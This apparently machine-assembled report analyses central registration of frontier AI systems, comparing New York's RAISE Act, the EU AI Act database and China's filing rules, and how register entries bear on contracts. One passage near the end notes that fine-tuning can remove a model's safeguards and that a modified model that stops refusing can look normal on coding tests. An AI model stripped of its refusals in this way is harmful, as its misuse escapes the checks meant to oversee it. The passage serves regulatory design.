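# Central registration of deployed frontier AI systems and its legal enforceability

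## Registration, licensing and legal effect

Central registration of frontier AI systems legally requires the companies behind the most capable AI models to enter facts about themselves or their systems in a register kept by a public authority. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what AI can currently do, and several laws set the threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. AI registers are new, but other kinds of register are very old, and entry in some of them has legal effect. A company comes into existence when the registrar enters it, and in many countries the buyer of a house becomes its owner only when the land registry records the transfer. Most of the writing on AI registers deals only with whether governments should keep one. It leaves out the separate question of whether an AI register could have similar legal effect, so that a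 contract made through an unregistered system would bind nobody.

### Registration and its neighbours

People confuse registration with three other duties: licensing, incident notification and public disclosure. Motoring has examples of all four. To register a car, the owner gives the motor vehicle department a name, an address and the vehicle's identification number, and the department issues plates without asking whether the owner can drive. Driving requires a licence, which an examiner may refuse. A driver who injures someone has to notify the police once, about that event. A filling station that posts its prices on a roadside board makes a public disclosure, which customers can use and no official needs to process.

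Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, defines registration as a formal requirement that a person, company, piece of property or type of good be known to a government agency before it may legally take part in the life of a jurisdiction. Registration requires no test of quality. A licensing authority, by contrast, reviews and deliberates before permitting something the law otherwise forbids. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, make a similar distinction and call registration more of a "check-the-box activity".

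They also warn that the names "registration" and "licence" mislead. In the United States, a pesticide maker "registers" its product with the Environmental Protection Agency, but it is really applying for a licence, because the agency weighs the pesticide's costs and benefits before approving it. Registration can also restrict entry as a licence does, by accident, if the form costs so much to complete that only a few firms can afford it. As a practical test, a scheme is a licence if the authority may reject a form that is complete and true, whatever the statute calls the scheme.

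Registration creates continuing duties, whereas a one-off notice of an event usually does not. Under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act, for example, people who agree to act for a foreign principal must register with the Department of Justice within ten days, then file a supplement within six months and report any changes.

Disclosure differs from registration in its audience, although the two often overlap. The US register of clinical trials is published so that patients and doctors can read it, but a register of frontier models could be kept entirely confidential.

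### What can go on the register

An AI register could list developers, models, deployments, agents or single actions. A register of developers lists companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and other large frontier developers must register in New York by 1 January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers). A register of models lists trained systems, as Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) proposed in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*. A register of deployments lists each use of a model in a particular service or organisation. New York City has kept something close to this for its own algorithmic tools since 2019. Its entries give the agency, the tool's purpose and the date its use began, according to *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024). A register of agents lists AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and act through tools. Singapore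 is building one for its public agencies and considering a national one, according to *S'pore exploring adapting web domain name system to track AI agents* (The Straits Times). A register of single actions would record individual actions, such as a large payment or a command to a power station, much as a US company registers each offering of securities as well as itself.

The choice of what to register limits what a missing entry could invalidate. A list of developers shows that a company exists, which was not in doubt for OpenAI, but does not help a court identify which model placed a disputed order.

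### Legal effect, and three sanctions for staying off the register

The legal effect of an act is the change in rights and duties that the law attaches to it. Signing a contract for the sale of a van, for example, obliges the seller to hand over the van and the buyer to pay for it. Lawmakers can remove all or part of this effect. A void contract has no effect. A voidable contract binds the parties until one with the right to cancel it does so. An unenforceable contract exists, but a court will not help the barred party to enforce it.

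If a manufacturer uses an unregistered model to order 10,000 circuit boards and the law provides only for a penalty, the order still binds both sides, and whoever broke the registration rule faces the penalty. Wilful violation of the Foreign Agents Registration Act can bring up to five years in prison and a fine of $250,000. For AI, McKernon and colleagues propose fining the developer a percentage of its annual turnover.

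Excluding an unregistered model from the market works earlier, by keeping the manufacturer from obtaining it. US makers of medical devices must list a device with the Food and Drug Administration before they sell it, and Hadfield and colleagues propose making it unlawful to deploy an unregistered model or use its services. Such a ban does not by itself determine what happens to the circuit boards if the manufacturer ignores it.

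Loss of legal effect applies to the order placed through the manufacturer's unregistered AI system. If the order is void, a supplier who has already made the boards cannot sue on the contract, even though the supplier broke no rule. If only the manufacturer is barred from enforcing the order, the supplier can still claim the price, but the manufacturer cannot demand the boards. A missing registry entry can therefore harm either the careless manufacturer or the innocent supplier, depending on how the legislature words the sanction.

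*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) comes close to proposing this third sanction for AI agents. It notes that companies cannot trade, cars cannot use public roads and ships cannot lawfully make international voyages until they are registered, and it proposes making registration a prerequisite for an agent to transact at all. But its mechanism is mostly technical. Each organisation's software checks an agent's credential against the register and blocks any agent without one, which excludes unregistered agents from the market. If an unregistered agent gets past the check and places an order, a court still has to decide whether the order binds anyone.

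Lawmakers can also reward registration with legal protections. Kevin Werbach's tiered registration scheme for AI agents, as Blycha and colleagues summarise it, gives deployers such protections once they register at the middle tier. A deployer who doesn't register doesn't breach or void any contract, but faces claims without those protections.

### The proposal of 2023 and what became of it

States have kept registers for as long as they have collected taxes. Hadfield traces the practice from official land maps and the surnames that the Qin dynasty imposed in China from the fourth century BCE, through guilds and chartered companies, to today's registers of cars, pesticides and stockbrokers. Given this history, Hadfield finds it striking that the United States had no register specifically for AI, though New York's new portal has since made that observation out of date.

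The modern proposal dates from July 2023 and was written by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, and Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher. They argued that governments knew only what AI companies chose to tell them, and that even the companies could only guess what their rivals had built. They proposed a national register of models at or slightly above the capabilities of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Developers would confidentially disclose each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would keep the model and its data files on their own machines. A developer who filed an inadequate or deceptive description would face substantial penalties, at minimum removal from the register. The registration office could be part of the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security,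 and they thought existing laws, such as those on export controls, might allow a start without new legislation.

Their argument that registration would separate scrupulous developers from those who deserve a closer look is weaker than the rest. A developer who ignores the duty does not appear on the register, so officials would have to discover the model some other way before they could learn anything from its absence. The ban on using unregistered models is more useful for this purpose, since it gives customers a reason to ask whether a model is registered.

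Within months, on 30 October 2023, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which imposed a narrower duty. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to use the Defense Production Act, a statute on supplies for national defence, to require reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations. These companies had to report their training plans, who owned the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), how they protected the weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. The order did not specify which tests to run. It also contained nothing like the ban on unregistered models, so a missing report did not affect whether customers could lawfully use the model.

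In September 2024, McKernon, Hadfield and colleagues published a full design for a register and noted that no existing model had yet crossed the executive order's reporting threshold. They left out licensing and mandatory safety standards because methods for testing AI were still immature, and a regulator would have been enforcing rules whose consequences nobody understood well. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting duty (*House Document 119-28*, 2025).

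The federal government has since moved back towards oversight, but on a voluntary basis. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, lets developers give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before wider release. An early draft would have made the review mandatory, according to *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (Tom's Hardware). The signed text cannot be read to authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, as *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (Mondaq) explains. That list does not include registration, but the order does not create a register either.

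### Two purposes

In the 2026 restatement Hadfield keeps the register of models, adds one for AI agents, and gives each a different job.

The register is meant to let the state see which models exist. Hadfield calls this legibility, a term from the scholar James Scott. A regulator can buy a car and crash it, but nobody outside the leading companies can rebuild a frontier model to study how training shaped it, and trade secrecy covers most of what the developers know. A register would give the same officials basic facts from every developer, so they could judge whether further rules were needed. Hadfield therefore sets the registration threshold at the point where the government's knowledge runs out, which may be well below or above the point where models become dangerous. The filing would be confidential, and developers would not have to run new tests.

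The register of AI agents is meant to let courts find who is responsible. To start a lawsuit, a claimant needs a defendant to name and an address for the court papers. Companies register an official agent to receive these papers, so a customer with a complaint does not have to track down the shareholders. Hadfield borrows an example from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, of an AI system told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. Such a system might sign supply contracts, hire people and set prices for months. If a shipment never arrived, the supplier or customer would need to know whose system it was, and a register entry would give them a name. Registration would not settle whether the named person is liable, which depends on ordinary contract and tort law.

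The register's two purposes call for different designs. Officials can learn about models from confidential files, but an injured customer needs a public entry. A rule that cancelled contracts because a model was unregistered would also need public entries, since it would be hard to defend if the people affected had no way to check the register. The 2023 proposal partly addresses this by letting customers ask a developer for evidence of registration while keeping the technical details secret.

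### Objections

Critics say registration is burdensome and useless and gives the state too much power. Guha, Cuéllar and colleagues warn that onerous filing would concentrate AI development in large firms and slow the outside researchers who produce much of the public knowledge about these models. The model-sharing site Hugging Face alone held over 120,000 models when they wrote. A high threshold exempts nearly all of those, though it will miss small models as they improve. Better evidence supports the charge that registers collect forms nobody uses. In a sample of US clinical trials, almost 55% broke the federal reporting rules, and officials avoided punishing the sponsors even though the law allowed penalties of thousands of dollars a day. Yet Guha and colleagues also cite evidence that hedge funds misreported less once they had to register, so a filing duty can change conduct in some industries.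 The worry about state power is harder to address through the register's design. When the June 2026 order gave officials a say in which firms get early access to new models, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said it could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, Tom's Hardware reported. In March the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, a step that a federal judge called "Orwellian", according to Tom's Hardware in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. An official who could cancel a company's contracts by removing it from a register would have more power over the company than that label gave.

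## The AI registers of New York, the European Union and China

New York, the European Union and China all require some AI companies to file with a public authority. New York's register lists companies. The EU is building a list of particular uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants, and requires a separate notification for the largest models. China lists algorithms and services offered to the public, and in practice a Chinese chatbot cannot launch publicly until officials have tested it.

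### New York

From 1 January 2027, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, even partly, unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid their share of the regulator's running costs. This registration rule is section 1428 of the General Business Law, set out in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026).

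The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a large frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a frontier developer that first passes $500 million during 2027 would have to register from January 2028. Until then it would have to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents, since those duties apply to frontier developers of any size.

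A bank or law firm that only buys AI does not have to register. It is less clear whether a company that modifies somebody else's model must do so. The operations count includes any fine-tuning a developer applies to an earlier model, and the National Law Review's compliance guide to the Act warns that such work needs closer assessment.

Because the rule uses the word "develop", a large developer that trains a frontier model in New York has to file even if only its own staff use the model.

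Developers file with the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services. In September 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, as deputy director for the RAISE Act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), which left developers just over seven weeks before the deadline.

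A developer sets up an account, confirms that the person filing is authorized to act for it, and submits the statement. The form covers the company's names, offices, owners and contacts, but the statute does not require a list of models. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model is transferred or the reported facts change materially.

DIGIT has little power over a statement after a developer files it. It prescribes the form, can ask for more information than the statute lists, and must publish the names of developers that have filed, without their contact details. But section 1428 does not let it refuse a complete and true statement, or suspend a developer that has filed one. This makes the system registration rather than licensing under the practical test in the previous section. The Act also lets DIGIT make rules and consider further reporting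 duties, such as requiring developers to submit their safety frameworks. Such a duty would not give DIGIT the power to approve the frameworks.

Most of what the state learns will come from other filings. Large developers must publish a safety framework and send DIGIT regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Under the department's current guidance, these summaries are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to the National Law Review guide. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also warn a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. A research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the frameworks, The Paypers reported, but under the Act neither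 body can stop a release because a framework is poor.

### What New York can do to a developer that does not file

If a developer misses the January deadline, DIGIT may, after giving notice and holding a hearing, charge it $1,000 for each day without a statement, plus whatever it owes towards the office's costs. The same daily charge applies to a developer that files false information and fails to correct it. A year without filing would cost $365,000 in daily charges, which is less than 0.1% of revenue even for a company just over the $500 million threshold. On its own, the charge gives developers little reason to file.

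The much larger figures in news reports come from section 1427, which lets the Attorney General sue a large developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The listed violations include misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unreported incidents, failure to follow the company's own safety framework, and failure to "publish or transmit a compliant document" that the Act requires.

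A disclosure statement looks like such a document, so the Attorney General could argue that an unregistered developer risks the million-dollar penalty as well as the daily one. Section 1428 supports this argument because it adds the daily charge to any other penalty under the Act. The developer would reply that the legislature set a specific and much smaller penalty for failing to file, and could add that the Act uses "file" for disclosure statements and "transmit" for the quarterly risk summaries. The Attorney General's reading seems slightly better, given Section 1428, but no court has had to decide between them. The Paypers reported that when the portal opened, a state spokesperson would not explain how the state planned to act against companies that don't register.

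The daily penalty provision is also loosely drafted. It refers to a "large frontier model", which the Act never defines, and to models operated "in part" in New York, although the duty covers models operated there in whole or in part. On a literal reading, a developer that operates its models entirely within the state would escape the daily penalty. A court would probably reject that reading, but a company's lawyers could argue for it.

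A second new office will help enforce the RAISE Act. On 17 November 2026 Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit for AI safety, standards, enforcement and transparency, which will lead her office's work on the act. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes the unit in *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) and notes that James's office has encouraged AI workers to come forward as whistleblowers. The unit was still hiring on 18 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). News reports on the portal name OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that have to register, but do not report that either has done so. The list that DIGIT publishes should show whether they have.

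Legislators have already reduced the penalties once. An earlier version of the Act set the maximums at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and Hochul signed the reduced version in March 2026. A new bill, known as RAISE Act 2.0, would raise the maximums to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. A repeat violation could then cost $90 million in a month, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. The bill would also cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, so a well-funded laboratory with few sales could no longer rely on the revenue test to avoid the law. If a missing statement counts as a violation under section 1427, the bill would raise the penalty for it from a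 trivial amount to a serious one.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires no comparable filing, although its requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports match New York's. It gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York gives them 72 hours. A similar Illinois law, which requires independent audits, takes effect at the beginning of 2027. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees the three laws as a de facto national standard for safety and incident reporting. That standard does not include registration, because a developer could comply fully with California's law without appearing on a state list.

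### The European Union's database of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act requires registration based on how a system is used. Under Article 49, the provider of a high-risk system listed in Annex III must register itself and the system before putting the system on the market or into service. Annex III covers sensitive uses in areas such as hiring, education, credit, policing and border control. The Act defines placing on the market as the first supply of a system in the EU in the course of commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays (current text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

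Under the EU AI Act, a software firm that sells a program for ranking job applicants would have to register it. A private employer that buys the program would not have to register, but a city council would have to register its use. The council also may not use a high-risk system that the provider has failed to register. A medical device that contains AI generally stays out of the database, because Article 49 covers the uses listed in the Act, and most AI in regulated products falls under product law instead.

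Under Article 71, the European Commission, the EU's executive, runs the database. Anyone can read most of it, but police, migration and border systems go into a closed section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers. Providers enter the information themselves, and nobody has to approve an entry before the product goes on sale.

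The provider must show beforehand that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality and human oversight. For most listed uses, the provider carries out this assessment itself. An outside body must assess some biometric systems, which makes their route to market more like licensing, but that body has no say over the database entry.

Registration also applies to some systems before they go on sale. A provider that wants to test a listed system on real people outside a supervised trial scheme must register the test and meet the Act's other conditions. The 2026 amendments also allow this kind of testing for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

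### The attempt to remove self-exempted systems

Article 6(3) lets a provider decide that its system is not high-risk, even though the use is on the list, if the system does a minor task that poses no significant risk, such as spotting duplicate job applications. The provider must still register the system under Article 49(2). On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping that duty as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package it presented as a way to cut compliance costs. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026) marks the proposed changes against the original Act.

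The proposal would have removed the only public sign that a provider had exempted itself. A firm that wrongly classed its applicant-ranking program as a clerical tool would have escaped the rules on testing, documentation and oversight, and a rejected applicant would have found no entry for the program in the register. The firm would still have had to write down its reasoning, but without a register entry, an authority would have needed some other reason to ask for it.

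The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), keeps the registration duty against the Commission's wishes, but shortens the form. Its preamble calls the registration of these systems "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". Providers must also document their assessment before release and give it to national authorities on request. The rest of Article 49 is unchanged. Parliament adopted the package on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

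The Omnibus did delay the duty, moving the start of obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The new law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The reasons given in its preamble are late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Obligations for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028, but most of those products do not enter the database. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, notes that the amendments withdrew nothing already in force. The database still has no enforcement record, because nobody has yet had to register a high-risk system in it.

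### Penalties in the EU

Once the duty applies, an authority that finds an unregistered high-risk system must first tell the provider to register it. If the provider does not, Article 83 requires the authority to restrict or prohibit the system, or to have it withdrawn or recalled. The provider can also be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum would be €30 million. New York's daily charge would take more than 80 years to reach $30 million.

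The fine clause, however, covers the provider duties listed in Article 16, and the only registration duty on that list is the one for high-risk systems under Article 49(1). A provider that fails to register a system it has judged not to be high-risk therefore falls outside the clause, unless the judgement was wrong. National penalty rules, which can differ from country to country, would have to cover the omission. Parliament and the member states insisted on keeping the duty to register these systems, but it has a weaker sanction than the duty to register high-risk ones.

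National market surveillance authorities, which police product rules, will do most of this work. The Commission's AI Office does it instead when a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model, or on one made within the same corporate group, with some exceptions for sectors that have their own supervisors. For example, the AI Office would normally supervise an applicant-ranking program that OpenAI built on its own model and sold, but a German authority would supervise the same program if a German software firm built it on OpenAI's model. The AI Office can inspect premises, impose fines and order a system off the market. When a national authority asks it to act, it should answer within four months, according to the preamble of the 2026 regulation.

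### How frontier models reach the EU's list

A general-purpose model such as the one behind ChatGPT does not go into the high-risk database merely because it is powerful, but a separate notification rule may apply to it. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has capabilities that create "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of New York's threshold. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The duty can therefore arise during training, months before the model is ready to sell.

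The provider may argue in its notification that the model does not pose systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model keeps its classification, and the provider keeps the duties that follow from it, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and reporting serious incidents. The provider can release the model without waiting for permission, but its filing, unlike one in New York, starts an official judgement about the model.

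New York and the EU also differ in what happens when a company doesn't file. DIGIT's list contains the developers that have filed, so a company can stay off it by breaking the law. The European Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, and it can add a model even if the provider never notified it, because it can designate models on its own initiative, including after a warning from its panel of scientific experts.

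Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary. These powers apply to a failure to notify, but not only to that.

### China's filing systems

China began by registering algorithms. Its rules on algorithmic recommendation took effect on 1 March 2022 and apply to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, such as news feeds and short-video apps. A provider must file within ten working days of starting such a service, through an online system run by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. If the papers are complete, the regulator has 30 working days to record the filing, issue a number and publish it. The provider must then display the number prominently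 on its site or app, with a link to the public entry.

Under the 2022 rules, a provider launches its service first and files afterwards. A provider that fails to file, or to display its filing number, gets a warning and an order to correct the failure. If it refuses, or the case is serious, officials can stop it from updating its content and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan, roughly $1,400 to $14,000. They can also cancel a filing that the provider obtained with false documents. The fine is small even next to New York's, but suspending updates is a heavier penalty for a news app, because it can no longer publish news.

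Generative AI came under a second set of rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, on 15 August 2023. Article 17 requires a provider whose public service can influence opinion to carry out a security assessment and complete the algorithm filing introduced in 2022. In practice, the regulator has also created a separate filing for large models, which, unlike the algorithm filing, must be completed before the service opens to the public. The provider applies to the internet regulator's office in its province, which reviews the application and passes it to the national regulator.

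China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document in February 2024 that tells providers to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from incitement to subvert the state to discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. The provider draws at least 1,000 of these at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The provider also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second, so a developer cannot pass with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything sensitive. Officials can also put their own questions to the model.

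A complete and truthful application can therefore fail because of how the model answers. That makes the scheme a licence under the test from the previous section, although its Chinese name, *bei'an*, means a filing for the record. Baidu, for example, presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, once it had official clearance.

China's internet regulator and six other departments may have called the procedure a filing to avoid the question of whether they had the power to introduce it. The country's Administrative Licensing Law does not let ministries and similar bodies create licences through their own rules, and the departments issued the 2023 measures as rules of this kind.

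Companies that build on a model someone else has already filed go through a simpler process. A travel company that adds an itinerary planner by connecting to a filed model, for example, generally registers the feature with its provincial office and does not repeat the whole assessment. It must show users the underlying model's name and number. This disclosure is more useful to an outsider than anything in New York's filing, because a user can trace a particular service to a particular approved model.

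The Cyberspace Administration counted 302 filed generative AI services at the end of 2024, 238 of them added that year, and 105 apps and features on the lighter track. By the end of March 2025, the number of filed services had reached 346. These are counts of services, many with narrow purposes, so they do not mean that China had hundreds of frontier models.

China's scheme has no computing threshold, so a company may have to file even for a small customer-facing chatbot. A very large model that a company uses only internally is exempt, because the 2023 measures do not cover AI that the developer does not offer to the public in mainland China. New York's rule, by contrast, covers a big developer's internal model but not a small company's chatbot.

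Chinese enforcement relies on taking services down. The 2023 measures apply the penalties in existing cybersecurity and data laws. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections or suspend the service. App stores also help enforce the rules. In the weeks before the measures took effect, Apple removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese store and told developers that such services needed official permission. In June 2025 the Cyberspace Administration reported that it had dealt with more than 3,500 products, including apps, mini-programs and AI agents, in the first stage of a campaign against misuse of AI. The campaign targeted unfiled services, among others, but the total also includes tools for making fake nude images and cloning voices, so it is not a count of filing violations.

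This gives China the only substantial enforcement record of the three, but the record is hard to use as evidence about registration because the regulator is enforcing a content test at the same time. A developer might file because it fears being off the register or because it cannot reach customers without passing the test, and the Chinese system does not separate the two.

### Contracts made through an unfiled system

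None of the three regimes makes a contract void, voidable or unenforceable because someone failed to file. New York comes closest, with the opening prohibition in section 1428. An unregistered developer that sells a subscription to its model violates that prohibition, and a customer might ask a court to refuse to enforce the bill. The Act creates no private right to sue over violations and leaves rights and remedies under other law unchanged, so the customer would have to rely on general contract law, under which courts sometimes refuse to enforce illegal bargains.

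The EU's AI Act regulates some contracts. A company that supplies components for a high-risk system must make a written agreement with the system's provider, setting out the information and technical access the provider needs. The 2026 regulation revised this requirement but added no rule on what happens to an agreement that doesn't meet it. The European Parliament's 2023 draft of the Act would have made certain unfair terms non-binding when a larger company imposed them on a small firm or start-up, but the final law left this clause out. An authority can order an unregistered system off the market, which stops future sales, but national contract law determines whether an earlier buyer still has to pay.

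In China, whether a missing filing voids a contract depends partly on the rank of the filing rules. Article 153 of the Civil Code voids an act that breaks a mandatory provision of a law or an administrative regulation, unless the provision is not meant to have that effect. The filing rules are departmental rules, which rank below both, so a missing filing does not by itself void a contract on this ground. A court could still void a contract that offended public order and good morals, but a party relying on that ground would need to argue that the missing filing was serious enough to meet that test.

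The three regimes have even less bearing on contracts that a customer makes by using AI than on contracts to supply it. Suppose the manufacturer from the previous section orders 10,000 circuit boards through an AI model whose developer never filed in New York. The developer has broken the law, but the manufacturer had no duty to file or to check whether the developer had, and the company selling the circuit boards may not know that a model was involved. Nothing in the RAISE Act releases either company from the order.

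## What a register entry must identify and contain

A legislature that wants registration to affect contracts, such as the manufacturer's order for circuit boards, must first choose a unit of registration, meaning the kind of thing that gets its own entry. The unit determines how many entries there are and how quickly they go out of date.

### From one entry to two million

A provider with one base model, four dated versions of it, 20,000 business customers that each run one deployment, and 2 million running agents would need 1, 4, 20,000 or 2 million entries, depending on whether each entry covers a model, a version, a deployment or an agent.

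A single entry for the base model records who trained it and roughly how large it is, and takes very little work to maintain. But it leaves out the differences between versions, which can be large. OpenAI published GPT-3 as a family of eight models whose sizes spanned three orders of magnitude, and McKernon and colleagues counted at least fifty models under the name by 2024. A judge who learned only that GPT-3 was registered would know little about the specific model in the case.

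If each of the four versions has its own entry, an authority can trace an incident to one version and have the provider withdraw it without affecting the other three. The authority still cannot distinguish a bank's help desk, which only answers questions, from a manufacturer's purchasing system, which spends money, if both run on the same version.

Registering all 20,000 deployments would show that difference, since each has its own purpose, tools and responsible company. It would also give the authority the provider's customer list. If every customer changed its tools or instructions once a month, this provider's deployments alone would require 240,000 amendments a year.

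With 2 million entries, the circuit-board supplier could look up the exact agent that placed the order. But an agent may run for only ten minutes, and its operator can copy it or merge it with another, so it is hard to say what one entry would cover.

The most practical arrangement is probably one entry per version, plus a short linked entry for any deployment that can sign contracts or make payments. The purchasing system would need a linked entry, unlike the help desk, and that entry would name the manufacturer, which is the company the supplier needs to find.

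McKernon and colleagues would reduce the work further by grouping versions into families, much as the Food and Drug Administration accepts one registration for drugs that differ only in dose. The developer would describe the most capable version in full and only name the others. To discourage developers from putting every version in one family, the proposal requires all members to meet the same security requirements and have the same open-source status. This gives regulators enough information to follow the most capable models, but it is too little for a rule about contracts because nobody can check which model is running from its name alone.

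### When a change needs a new entry

New York's form collects information about the company. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, opening a new office in the state may therefore count as a material change and require a new filing, while replacing the model with a much stronger one does not. DIGIT can ask for more information, and if it required a list of models, each release would arguably become a material change too.

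The EU's test is whether the system has undergone a "substantial modification". The text Osborne Clarke reproduces defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements), and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A firm that planned from the start to retrain its applicant-ranking program every month could do so without triggering the test. If it began selling the program as a tool for choosing whom to dismiss, the intended purpose would have changed. Careful providers therefore have room to update their systems, but providers also have an incentive to describe their future plans broadly.

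McKernon and colleagues would require a full entry for a new version that exceeds the family's previous maximum by 20% in size, training compute or training data, or by a similar margin on a test of dangerous capabilities. They would also require one for any version released more than three years after the first registration, but this rule would rarely matter because a separate rule already puts any version deployed after two years into a new family.

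The 20% rule can miss models changed by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning turned GPT-3 into ChatGPT, and it can also remove a model's safeguards, as researchers showed with BadLlama, a modified Llama 2. Both kinds of change take far less computing power than the original training. The capability test could catch such a model only once tests of this kind become reliable.

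A rule that covered only changes to the weights would miss other important changes. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far various changes moved a coding agent's behaviour from its default. For the open model Qwen3.5-27B, three ordinary changes in how a provider ran the model moved behaviour by 4.6 to 13.5 units. Three altered copies of the weights, including one modified to stop refusing requests, moved it by only 1.7 to 3.1. The agent that no longer refused was the more dangerous one, yet it looked almost normal on coding tasks. A register therefore needs separate triggers for changes to the weights and changes to how a provider runs them.

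Fine-tuning creates new weights, so it should require a new version entry that names the parent version. New tools or a new system prompt (the standing instructions a provider or customer gives the model) do not change the weights. They should require an amendment to the deployment entry, at least when they let the system do something new, such as pay suppliers. A prompt change that only rewords a greeting should not require a filing.

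Routing means sending some requests to one model and some to another, often to save money. The deployment entry should list every model used, because otherwise a customer who looks up the large model may not know that some answers come from a small one. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one. The two share no weights, so the new model needs its own entry, and the register can show the connection only if the developer discloses it.

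Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can alter a copy, and the developer cannot recall it. The developer's entry can describe only the original release. Anyone who puts an altered copy into commercial service would have to file an entry for it, but an anonymous user who has removed the safeguards is unlikely to do so.

### What the existing filings ask for

The table compares New York's disclosure statement, the form for high-risk systems in Annex VIII of the AI Act as adopted in 2024, China's 2022 algorithm filing, and the register that McKernon and colleagues proposed. A dash means the rule or proposal does not name the item.

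| Information | New York | EU, Annex VIII | China | 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | All business names; main office and New York offices; three contacts | Name, address and contact details, also for any authorised representative | Name | Legal and trade names, registration number, legal form, address, emergency contact |
| Owners | Holders of 5% or more, or 50% or more if publicly traded | – | – | Optional |
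| Model or system | – | Trade name and a reference that identifies the system | Type of algorithm | Family name and a unique name for each version |
| Purpose | – | Intended purpose and supported functions | Form of service and field of application | Main purposes and major other uses found in development |
| Technical facts | – | Short description of inputs and operating logic | – | Size, training compute, amount and type of data, outline of architecture |
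| Tests | – | Declaration of conformity and any outside certificate | Self-assessment report | Methods and results of the developer's own tests |
| Security and monitoring | – | – | – | Protection of weights, data and code; monitoring after release |
| Openness | – | – | – | Licence; public access to weights, data and code |
| Status | – | On the market, withdrawn or recalled; countries of sale | – | On the market or withdrawn; release date |
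| Timing | Before operating; renewal every two years or on certain changes | Before sale, with a duty to keep it current | Within ten working days of launch | Before public release, then a check twice a year |

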